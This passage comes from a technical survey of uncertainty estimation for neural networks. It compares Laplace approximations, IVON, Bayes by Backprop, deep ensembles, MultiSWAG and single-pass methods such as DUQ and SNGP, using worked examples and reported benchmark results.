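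| Towards infinity | 1 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

At $x=1$ the spread of $w$ hardly affects the prediction. Far from the data, each draw of $w$ gives a probability near 0 or 1. With ten images, about 4% of the draws are negative and give a probability near 0 that there is a pedestrian, so the average stays below 1. With more data, the variance of $w$ shrinks, unlike the spread of fixed-rate dropout, and the limit on confidence rises.

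### Making the Hessian manageable

A network with millions of weights needs a simpler Hessian. The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight and ignores correlations. The Kronecker-factored version keeps approximate correlations within each layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian block has $10^{12}$ entries, which the method approximates by

$$H_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes B$$

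Here $A$ is computed from the layer's inputs and $B$ from the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The Kronecker product $A\otimes B$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times $B$. The program stores only two matrices of a million entries each and can invert them separately, because $(A\otimes B)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$.

Maddox and colleagues found directions in which the loss of PreResNet-164 curves downwards. A Laplace approximation that used the exact Hessian would give a negative variance in those directions. Practical versions avoid this by replacing the Hessian with an approximation such as the Gauss–Newton matrix, which can't have negative curvature.

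A last-layer Laplace approximation is simpler still because it keeps all earlier layers fixed and fits a Gaussian only to the weights that turn the final features into class scores. When Kristiadi and colleagues timed the versions with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fitting took 23 seconds for the last layer and 78 seconds for the Kronecker-factored version on all layers. Predictions for the whole test set took 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 with the last-layer version and 151 with the Kronecker-factored one, which needed 20 sampled networks.

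### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer can keep a two-class ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. Let $\phi$ be the features that the earlier layers compute, and let the last-layer weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Far enough out, both the score $\mu^\top\phi$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}$ grow in proportion to the distance. Their ratio levels off, as in the one-weight example, and the confidence has the limit

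$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\alpha x)\le\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance in any direction. The result holds for any Gaussian with some variance in every direction, whether or not it approximates a posterior. But if that smallest variance is tiny, the bound is practically 1 and offers no protection. The proof also relies on the approximate averaging formula.

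With that formula, the Gaussian never changes which of the two classes the network prefers, so the engineer can lower the confidence without losing accuracy. The engineer still has to choose the prior variance, and a larger one reduces confidence on familiar images as well as far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance after training, using ordinary validation images and random noise, and aimed for low confidence on the noise. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, average confidence on strongly scaled noise fell from 99% to 51%, whereas temperature scaling left it at 98%. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96% to 76%.

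The theorem no longer applies with ten classes, and the experiments are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On noise far from the training data, the last-layer version reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 99% to 17%. It left the confidence of a network trained on handwritten digits at 99.9%, while the Kronecker-factored version on all layers reduced that network's confidence to 56%. The gains were small on more realistic unfamiliar images. When the task was to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the last-layer version raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964, and the Kronecker-factored version lowered it to 0.948.

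A last-layer method also can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. If they map a moose to nearly the same features as a cyclist, a Gaussian over the final weights treats the two images almost identically. *Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, Laurent et al., 2024) raises this limitation and notes that signs of unfamiliar objects often appear in earlier layers.

### Adding noise to a finished network

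Franchi and colleagues convert a trained network by adding noise to its normalisation layers, which most modern designs contain. Such a layer rescales a value $h$ using a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat s$, multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. Their version, the Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network (ABNN), computes

$$u=\frac{h-\hat\mu}{\hat s}\,\gamma(1+\varepsilon)+\beta,\qquad\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

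If the rescaled value is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0, an ordinary layer outputs 1. The noisy layer outputs 1.3 with $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 0.6 with $\varepsilon=-0.4$. The engineer fine-tunes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for a few epochs. Franchi and colleagues usually make three or four fine-tuned copies. They train each with extra loss on a random selection of classes to keep the copies from becoming too similar.

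Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took 1.7 hours, or 2.0 hours with ABNN. ABNN lowered the NLL from 0.211 to 0.160, the same as the Laplace baseline, while an ensemble reached 0.136 after 6.8 hours. For unknown objects in street scenes, ABNN reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 39% to 22% on the MUAD driving dataset, but the rate stayed at 29% on BDD-Anomaly. Franchi and colleagues didn't test Laplace on street scenes because adapting it to networks that label every pixel isn't straightforward.

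The objection to fixed-rate dropout seems to apply to ABNN too. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the amount of data, so its size relative to the signal in each layer never changes. Fine-tuning can only alter how much the noise affects the final output.

### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop (2015) gives each weight its own Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and learns both by gradient descent on $F(q)$. At each step it draws each weight as $w=m+s\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and computes the loss with the sampled weights. At test time it draws several networks and averages their predictions.

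For a single weight whose loss per image is $\frac12h(w-w^*)^2$, a spread of $s$ adds $\frac12Nhs^2$ to the expected loss over $N$ images. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the KL term contributes $s^2/(2\alpha^2)-\ln s$. The sum is lowest at

$$s^2=\frac{1}{Nh+1/\alpha^2}$$

which is also the Laplace variance. On a less regular loss the two methods differ, because Laplace uses the curvature at one point while variational inference averages the loss over the whole width of $q$.

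Bayes by Backprop showed several weaknesses in large networks. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it doubles the number of learnable parameters and adds considerable overhead to training and prediction. The random draws make SGD's gradients noisier, and treating the weights as independent makes the Gaussian too narrow. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the independent Gaussian that minimises $F$ has only 19% of each weight's true variance.

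In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) tested Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-20, partly because the method is difficult to use on larger problems. Its NLL was 0.289, compared with 0.288 for ordinary SGD, and it was slightly less accurate, so its extra parameters brought no improvement on this test. Earlier work had improved on Bayes by Backprop with updates that use curvature, but one such method roughly doubled the computation needed for training because it had to square the gradient of every image separately.

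### IVON

Shen and colleagues introduced Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), which minimises the same kind of objective at close to the cost of Adam, a widely used optimiser. It also learns a mean and a standard deviation per weight, but it gets the spread from the gradient that it already computes for the mean. At a random draw $w$, with gradient $\hat g$, its estimate of the curvature is

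$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{w-m}{s^2}$$

Suppose $m=1$ and $s=0.1$. A draw at 1.1 has a slope of 0.5 and a draw at 0.9 has a slope of −0.3. The two estimates are $0.5\times0.1/0.01=5$ and $0.3\times0.1/0.01=3$, with an average of 4. This is the curvature, since the slope changes by 0.8 over a distance of 0.2. IVON keeps a running average $h$ of these noisy estimates, with a correction that stops it from becoming negative, and sets

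$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay. With $h=4$ and negligible weight decay, $s$ is 0.1 for 25 training images and 0.05 for 100. The program also divides each step of the mean by $h+\delta$, so it takes smaller steps where the loss curves steeply.

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each optimiser:

| Training method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
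|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 sampled networks | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

Most of the gain in accuracy and NLL over SGD came from the mean weights, which need only one pass per image. Sampling mattered more for calibration. All methods took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. IVON also trained GPT-2 language models with up to 773 million weights, a scale that variational methods had not reached before. In their abstract, Shen and colleagues describe its cost as nearly identical to Adam's, but the two GPT-2 models with detailed timings took about a fifth longer to train, which they attribute partly to unoptimised code.

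On the smaller CIFAR-10 test, IVON's NLL was 0.219 and SWAG's was 0.230. IVON and SWAG were almost equal at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, with AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.889 respectively. IVON's inventors ran these tests, so the results aren't enough to show which method is better.

Training with IVON can fail if the curvature estimate starts at a poor value. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.7% with a starting value of 0.5 but only 9.9%, no better than guessing, with 0.001. The GPT-2 runs used 0.001 successfully, so a value that works for one network can fail on another. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, which many vision networks use. Their ImageNet network used a different normalisation layer.

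### IVON since 2024

Other researchers have used IVON to fine-tune models that answer questions about images or sound. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) uses it to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports that sampling during training adds only about 1% overhead. In that study, averaging eight draws improved calibration compared with using the mean weights but barely changed accuracy. It also reports that some settings need careful tuning.

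*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) tested whether networks trained on pictures of clothing could tell them apart from unfamiliar images of handwritten characters. Monte Carlo dropout came close to IVON, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.82, while Laplace scored 0.68 and SGD 0.67. The paper proposes a different method, so it was not promoting IVON.

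*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports the most negative result, that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds even with the best settings from an exhaustive search. The network had only 83 weights and 200 training examples, so this is weak evidence about large vision networks. It is a more relevant warning for engineers with small models and little data, who might expect a Bayesian method to suit them best.

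Sampling at test time still requires a lot of computation with IVON, and Shen and colleagues doubt that the extra computation for sampling can easily be removed. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) tries to avoid it at test time by estimating uncertainty from trained IVON networks without sampling weights.

### Costs compared with SWAG

The numbers of passes below are those in the main experiments, except for Bayes by Backprop, and an engineer can often use fewer.

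| Method | Source of the spread | Extra training | Storage | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random switching of units | None if the network already uses dropout | One set of weights | 10 to 1,000 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | Curvature at the trained weights, all layers | None, but curvature must be computed from the training data | Weights plus two matrices per layer | 20 |
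| Laplace, last layer | Curvature at the trained weights, last layer | As above, for one layer | Weights plus a last-layer covariance | 1, plus cheap last-layer draws |
| ABNN | Noise in the normalisation layers | A few epochs of fine-tuning per copy | Weights plus small copies of the normalisation parameters | 9 |
| Bayes by Backprop | A learned standard deviation per weight | A full training run with noisier gradients | Two values per weight | Several |
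| IVON | A running estimate of curvature | A full training run, up to about a fifth slower than Adam | Two values per weight | 1 with mean weights, 64 with sampling |
| SWAG | Movement of the weights under SGD | Little or none beyond an ordinary run, or a few epochs from a trained network | $K+2$ values per weight, usually 22 | 30 |

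## Deep ensembles and ensembles of SWAG models

SWAG, dropout and the Laplace approximation all vary the weights around a single trained network. A deep ensemble instead averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random initial weights. Researchers had long used ensembles to raise accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed them as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods for estimating uncertainty.

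### Training a deep ensemble

The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. The usual negative log-likelihood (NLL) already is one.
2. Create $M$ copies of the network with different random weights. The recommended default is $M=5$.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order. The copies never interact, so they can train in parallel.
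4. Run each new image through all the copies and average their softmax outputs.

Adversarial training, an optional step, adds altered images to the training set, with every pixel shifted slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. This helped on some datasets, but its effect shrank as the ensemble grew.

A network that predicts a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's variance is then

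$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. If three networks put the pedestrian at 20, 22 and 24 metres, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 22 metres with a variance of about 3.7. The networks' own noise estimates contribute 1, and their disagreement contributes the other 2.7.

Many older ensembles trained each member on a random resample of the training data. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Random initial weights and random image orders made the members different enough.

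On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. An ensemble of five reached 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten reached 18.7% and 0.789. The second five networks took as much computation as the first five but reduced error and NLL far less, which helps explain why, as Gillis and Trappenberg report, five members are a common choice.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Monte Carlo dropout remained highly confident about some letters, whereas the ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly as they added members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble used for driving has the same weakness, because if all five networks confidently classify a moose as a cyclist, their average is confident too.

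### Why independent starts help

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities never has a worse NLL or Brier score than its members do on average, because both scores are convex functions of the probabilities. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has an NLL of 0.511. The best member may score better than the ensemble, as the first network does here.

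For the Brier score, the gain from averaging is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. In the two-class example, the members predict 0.9 and 0.3 and score 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25. The ensemble scores 0.16, and the difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two predictions. Averaging identical predictions gains nothing, so the members must be good and also make different predictions.

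*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the diversity of independently trained networks with that of networks sampled around a single run. The sampling methods were random directions in weight space, dropout, a diagonal Gaussian and a low-rank Gaussian. Both Gaussians resembled the one used in SWAG. The measure of diversity was the share of images that two networks classify differently, divided by the error rate, because less accurate networks disagree more by chance. At similar accuracy, the independently trained networks were more diverse than those sampled by any of the four methods. The gap was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

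They also showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far several predictive distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical:

| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one run | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one run | 0.087 |
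| Diagonal Gaussian around one run | 0.034 |

The favoured explanation is that different initial weights lead to different modes, and that functions vary much more between modes than within one. A straight line in weight space between two trained networks crosses a region of high loss. Curved paths of low loss can connect the networks, but predictions change along these paths even while accuracy stays the same, so connected modes can still represent different functions.

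The evidence for this is good, but the table probably exaggerates SWAG's disadvantage. Fort and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to the last steps of ordinary training, when the learning rate had usually fallen. SWAG keeps the learning rate high. Many of the experiments also used small networks.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one weight setting is correct and averages over several only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble can instead combine its members into a model that none of them could represent alone, which should help when no single setting is correct.

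Wilson and Izmailov dispute this because every member of a deep ensemble has the same architecture and minimises the same loss. If enough data arrived to leave only one good solution, all the members would converge on it, just as the posterior would. They also argue that a good estimate of the Bayesian integral doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. A network from another mode adds much more to the average than a second network from the same mode, which makes nearly the same predictions as the first.

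They tested this on a small regression problem where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could compute the Bayesian prediction almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that prediction than a variational approximation did. The variational approximation was badly overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks brought the ensemble even closer, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly helped.

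An ensemble is still a crude approximation of the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large one would not match it, because every member is at a local minimum of the loss. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) adds that training runs from different starting points may reach the same mode, and that weighting members equally is wrong if some modes are much more probable than others. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a variant that brings ensembles closer to posterior inference by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior. But according to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, even ensembles with theoretical guarantees of convergence don't beat plain ones.

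If an ensemble is a Bayesian average that ignores the width of each mode, as Wilson and Izmailov suggest, then including that width should improve the ensemble. This prediction is more useful than deciding whether to call ensembles Bayesian.

### MultiSWAG

MultiSWAG restores the width by fitting a SWAG Gaussian to each of $M$ independent training runs:

$$q(w)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\mathcal N\left(w_{\text{SWA}}^{(m)},\,\Sigma^{(m)}\right)$$

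Here $w_{\text{SWA}}^{(m)}$ and $\Sigma^{(m)}$ are the mean and covariance from run $m$. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian and averaged all their predictions. Training took no longer than for a plain ensemble, but five runs required 100 forward passes per image instead of five. They proposed MultiSWA for cases where that is too slow. It averages the predictions of the $M$ SWA networks and needs only $M$ passes.

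On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian blur, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than plain ensembles when there were few training runs. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG's NLL was clearly lower even with many runs, and the trends were similar for other corruptions. Since MultiSWA also beat plain ensembles, some of the improvement must come from averaging weights rather than from the Gaussians SWAG fits to them.

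In a second experiment, Wilson and Izmailov studied double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, in one version with 20% of the training labels shuffled. Conventional training produced a marked rise in test error at intermediate widths. SWAG reduced this rise, and MultiSWAG removed it, so test error fell with each increase in width.

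### Local spread in larger ensembles

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested the prediction on a larger scale and found that it fails for large ensembles. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the film-review sentences of SST-2 and the molecules of QM9, for which networks predict an energy. They used two network sizes for CIFAR-10 and one for each of the other datasets. They trained every network 30 times from different starting points and built random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members.

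To each trained network they added SWA, SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a refined Laplace version that bends the Gaussian into a more flexible shape. Their main measure was the expected log predictive density, which is the NLL with its sign reversed. The table gives each method's average rank on this measure, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

| Members | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Refined Laplace |
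|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | **1.4** | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | **1.7** | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | **2.4** | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

SWAG was clearly the best choice for a single model, but plain ensembles overtook it somewhere between five and ten members. Ranks hide the size of the differences, which the NLLs show for the larger CIFAR-10 network and for CIFAR-100:

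| Members | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, SWA | CIFAR-10, SWAG | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, SWA | CIFAR-100, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.146 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 |

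On CIFAR-100, the number of ensemble members mattered much more than the method. Going from one plain network to 20 lowered the NLL by 0.267, while switching between plain networks and SWAG at 20 members changed it by only 0.017. The results for 20 members are less certain than they look, because any two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least 10 of them.

Jordahn and colleagues checked several possible explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples brought no further improvement, so sampling noise was not the cause. Equal weighting was not the cause either, because when they fitted the members' weights to validation data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the weights were almost exactly equal. This result also weakens the objection about unequal modes, at least in practice.

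On the same two datasets, reducing the spread of the Gaussians almost always improved the ensembles. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate spread outperformed both the full spread and the plain ensemble, most clearly at five and ten members. A spread that suits a single SWAG model is therefore too wide for a member of a large ensemble.

Calibration is a likely reason. Averaging the members' predictions usually raises accuracy, but it can't raise mean confidence above that of the members, because the highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. This helps when the members are overconfident, but it makes an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG model had an accuracy of 74.4% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.020, so its mean confidence was at most about 0.76. An ensemble of 20 SWAG models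 reached an accuracy of 79.4%, so it was underconfident by at least about 0.03, and its ECE was 0.079. For plain networks, the ECE fell from 0.066 with one member to 0.019 with two, then rose to 0.049 with 20.

Jordahn and colleagues tuned each SWAG model for its own predictions, and they suggest tuning them jointly instead. Their result is therefore evidence against combining many individually tuned SWAG models, but not against local spread in general.

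Jordahn and colleagues found that ensembles with local spread usually had a higher AUROC than plain ones when separating familiar inputs from those of another dataset, such as house numbers for the CIFAR networks. But with 10 or 20 members, the advantage was very small and often came with worse predictions on familiar data. The best method also varied between datasets, and SWA ensembles beat SWAG ensembles on the molecules. These findings don't contradict MultiSWAG's results on blurred images, because Jordahn and colleagues didn't test corrupted images.

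They also tried ensembles of networks trained with dropout and with IVON. The overall pattern was the same, except that dropout kept its lead in large ensembles on the film reviews and molecules. They suspect this lead came from stronger protection against overfitting rather than from sampling. IVON never reached a useful solution on the molecules.

### Choosing for a given training budget

With enough computation for only one training run, SWAG is the best of these five methods on familiar data, if there is time for the extra forward passes at prediction. But SWAG sometimes takes more training than one ordinary run. For the smaller image networks, Jordahn and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and then collected snapshots for another 100, so one SWAG model needed about as many epochs as two plain networks. On CIFAR-100, the two plain networks had a better NLL than SWAG (0.885 against 0.960).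 For the larger CIFAR-10 network, collecting snapshots added only 25 epochs to 200, and SWAG had a better NLL than two plain networks (0.146 against 0.161).

These figures exclude the search for a learning rate. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 rates for every image network and collected a full set of snapshots at each rate. A team that has to repeat such a search could train several plain networks in the same time.

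With two runs, MultiSWAG has a clear advantage. With five, SWAG, SWA and plain ensembles performed almost equally well, so the choice should depend on the computation needed at prediction time. Processing 30 camera frames per second takes 150 forward passes per second with five plain or SWA networks, but 3,000 with MultiSWAG at 20 draws per run. Five SWAG models with 20 stored deviations each also take up as much memory as 110 networks. From ten runs upwards, plain ensembles are simpler and usually better.

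Jordahn and colleagues recommend a last-layer Laplace approximation when memory allows only a few ensemble members. A team mainly worried about unknown objects might accept slightly worse predictions on familiar images in return for local spread, but the gain is small, so the team should first measure it on its own data.

### Cheaper ensembles

Snapshot ensembles get several members from one training run. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, and the network saved at the end of each cycle becomes a member. Fort and colleagues tested a related sampling method with three cycles of 50 epochs, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks from different cycles of the same run were significantly less diverse than networks from independent runs, probably because they shared a starting point. The cycles must also run one after another, whereas independent networks can train at the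 same time.

BatchEnsemble lets all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $m$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix made from two short vectors:

$$W_m=W\circ(r_ms_m^\top)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 values to the one million shared weights, so five members need 1.01 million values instead of five million. All members can also run in one batched pass. However, they can differ only in how they rescale the rows and columns of the same matrix. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) shows that this confines them to a small part of the weight space that a deep ensemble can explore. On handwritten digits, the members behaved essentially like one network, which removes most of the disagreement that an engineer could use as a warning.

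A multi-input network takes several images at once and has a separate output for each. During training the images differ, so the network develops partly separate pathways. At test time, the program feeds the same image to every input and averages the outputs. This requires only one forward pass, but the pathways share the capacity of one network.

### Can one larger network do the same?

An engineer with enough computation for five networks could instead use it for one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a suitable larger network offers the same benefits, including on shifted data. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score on both the CIFAR-10 test set and a newly collected version of it. The two approaches mostly improved on a single ResNet-18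 for the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the new ones.

They also looked at disagreement itself. If $U(p)=1-\sum_cp_c^2$ measures the uncertainty of a prediction, the ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p)=\text{disagreement}+\text{average uncertainty of the members}$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the first section's example, three networks each gave the figure in the rain a probability of 0.5 of being a pedestrian, and gave the moose 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The total is 0.5 in both cases. For the figure in the rain it consists entirely of the members' own uncertainty, while for the moose it splits into 0.27 of disagreement and 0.23 of the members' own uncertainty.

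Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but only by as much as the members' own uncertainty predicted. When that uncertainty was the same, they disagreed almost equally on both, so disagreement gave little additional indication that an image was unfamiliar. In a problem simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, exact inference did produce more disagreement on unfamiliar data than the members' own uncertainty predicted. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples and advise caution in using disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

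In a further test of 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, a single network's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on shifted ones quite well, and ensembles followed the same trend. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images than their members, but no more accurate than a single network that matched them on familiar images. The same was true of ensembles that mixed architectures, and of dropout, BatchEnsemble and multi-input networks.

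The objection is convincing for ordinary distribution shift but less so for the moose. The shifted test sets contained the same classes as the training data, so the study doesn't show whether disagreement helps with objects outside those classes.

Abe and colleagues themselves give the main practical argument for ensembles, that a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy to train. An engineer can build an ensemble by rerunning a working training script with new random seeds and expect an improvement, while a larger network may need a new design and new settings. The larger network may also need as much computation per image as the ensemble. When an equally good single network is available, they see only cost and convenience as reasons to prefer the ensemble.

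## Estimating uncertainty in one forward pass

A car may not have time to run an ensemble or many SWAG samples on every camera frame. Single-pass methods run one network once per image. The last-layer Laplace approximation comes close to this, but it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Distance-aware networks constrain those earlier layers and measure how far an image lies from the training images. Evidential networks instead output a distribution over class probabilities.

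### Feature collapse

The features of an image are the numbers that the network computes just before the class scores. Training shapes them only to separate the known classes, so images that look nothing alike may have the same features, a problem called feature collapse. For example, if a network tells cyclists from pedestrians by the width of the shape on the road, a moose may have the same features as a cyclist because it is also wide.

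*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates feature collapse with two clusters of points in a plane, one per class. An unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. The paper also compares two versions of a method that measures distance between features, this time on photographs. With constrained features, the method separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.959. Without the constraint, the AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, even though the network still classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The two versions also used different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap.

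### Spectral normalisation

The constraint keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. If $h(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, it requires

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of images, with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the image from moving the features a long way.

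Residual networks make the lower bound easier to achieve because each block adds a correction to its input, $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. If $g_l$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $a<1$, the block's outputs for two inputs are at least $1-a$ times as far apart as the inputs. With $a=0.5$, two inputs 10 units apart have outputs at least 5 units apart.

Spectral normalisation controls $a$ through the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the program computes an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of this norm. If $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the program replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$. With an estimated norm of 3 and a limit of 0.9, this multiplies every entry of $W$ by 0.3.

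The guarantee weakens with depth. Ten blocks with $a=0.5$ could shrink a distance to $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, of its original size. Batch normalisation can also undo the limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch normalisation layers that stretched distances up to about twelvefold, so they constrained those layers too.

Distance between images is a doubtful measure of similarity, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not its meaning. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the strength of the constraint in three distance-aware methods. They found no clear tendency for stronger constraints to improve the uncertainty estimates, and suspect that the distance measure is the reason. Spectral normalisation may help in practice, but the theory doesn't establish that it keeps the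 features of an unfamiliar object, such as a moose, separate from those of a known class, such as cyclists.

### Distance to class centres

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), the method of *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), replaces softmax with one centre $e_c$ per class in feature space. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) gives its formula for the similarity between an image and a class:

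$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_ch(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the number of values in a centre, and $\sigma$ is a length scale that the engineer chooses. The network picks the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty estimate.

DUQ is hard to train with many classes. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to class centres that become noisy with only 600 images per class. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) instead attributes the problem to DUQ's original gradient penalty, and reports success with spectral normalisation and careful tuning. DUQ also confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. For example, a half-hidden figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist lies far from both class centres,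 as an unfamiliar object would.

### SNGP

Spectral-normalised Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) starts from a question about the worst case. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, ask which prediction loses least if the correct labels outside the training domain could be anything. For the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the answer is

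$$p(y\mid x)=P_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-P_{\text{in}}(x)\bigr)\frac1K$$

where $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$ the prediction learned there and $K$ the number of classes. If a three-class network gives "pedestrian" 0.9 but the image has only a 0.2 chance of belonging to the domain, the best answer is $0.2\times0.9+0.8/3\approx0.45$.

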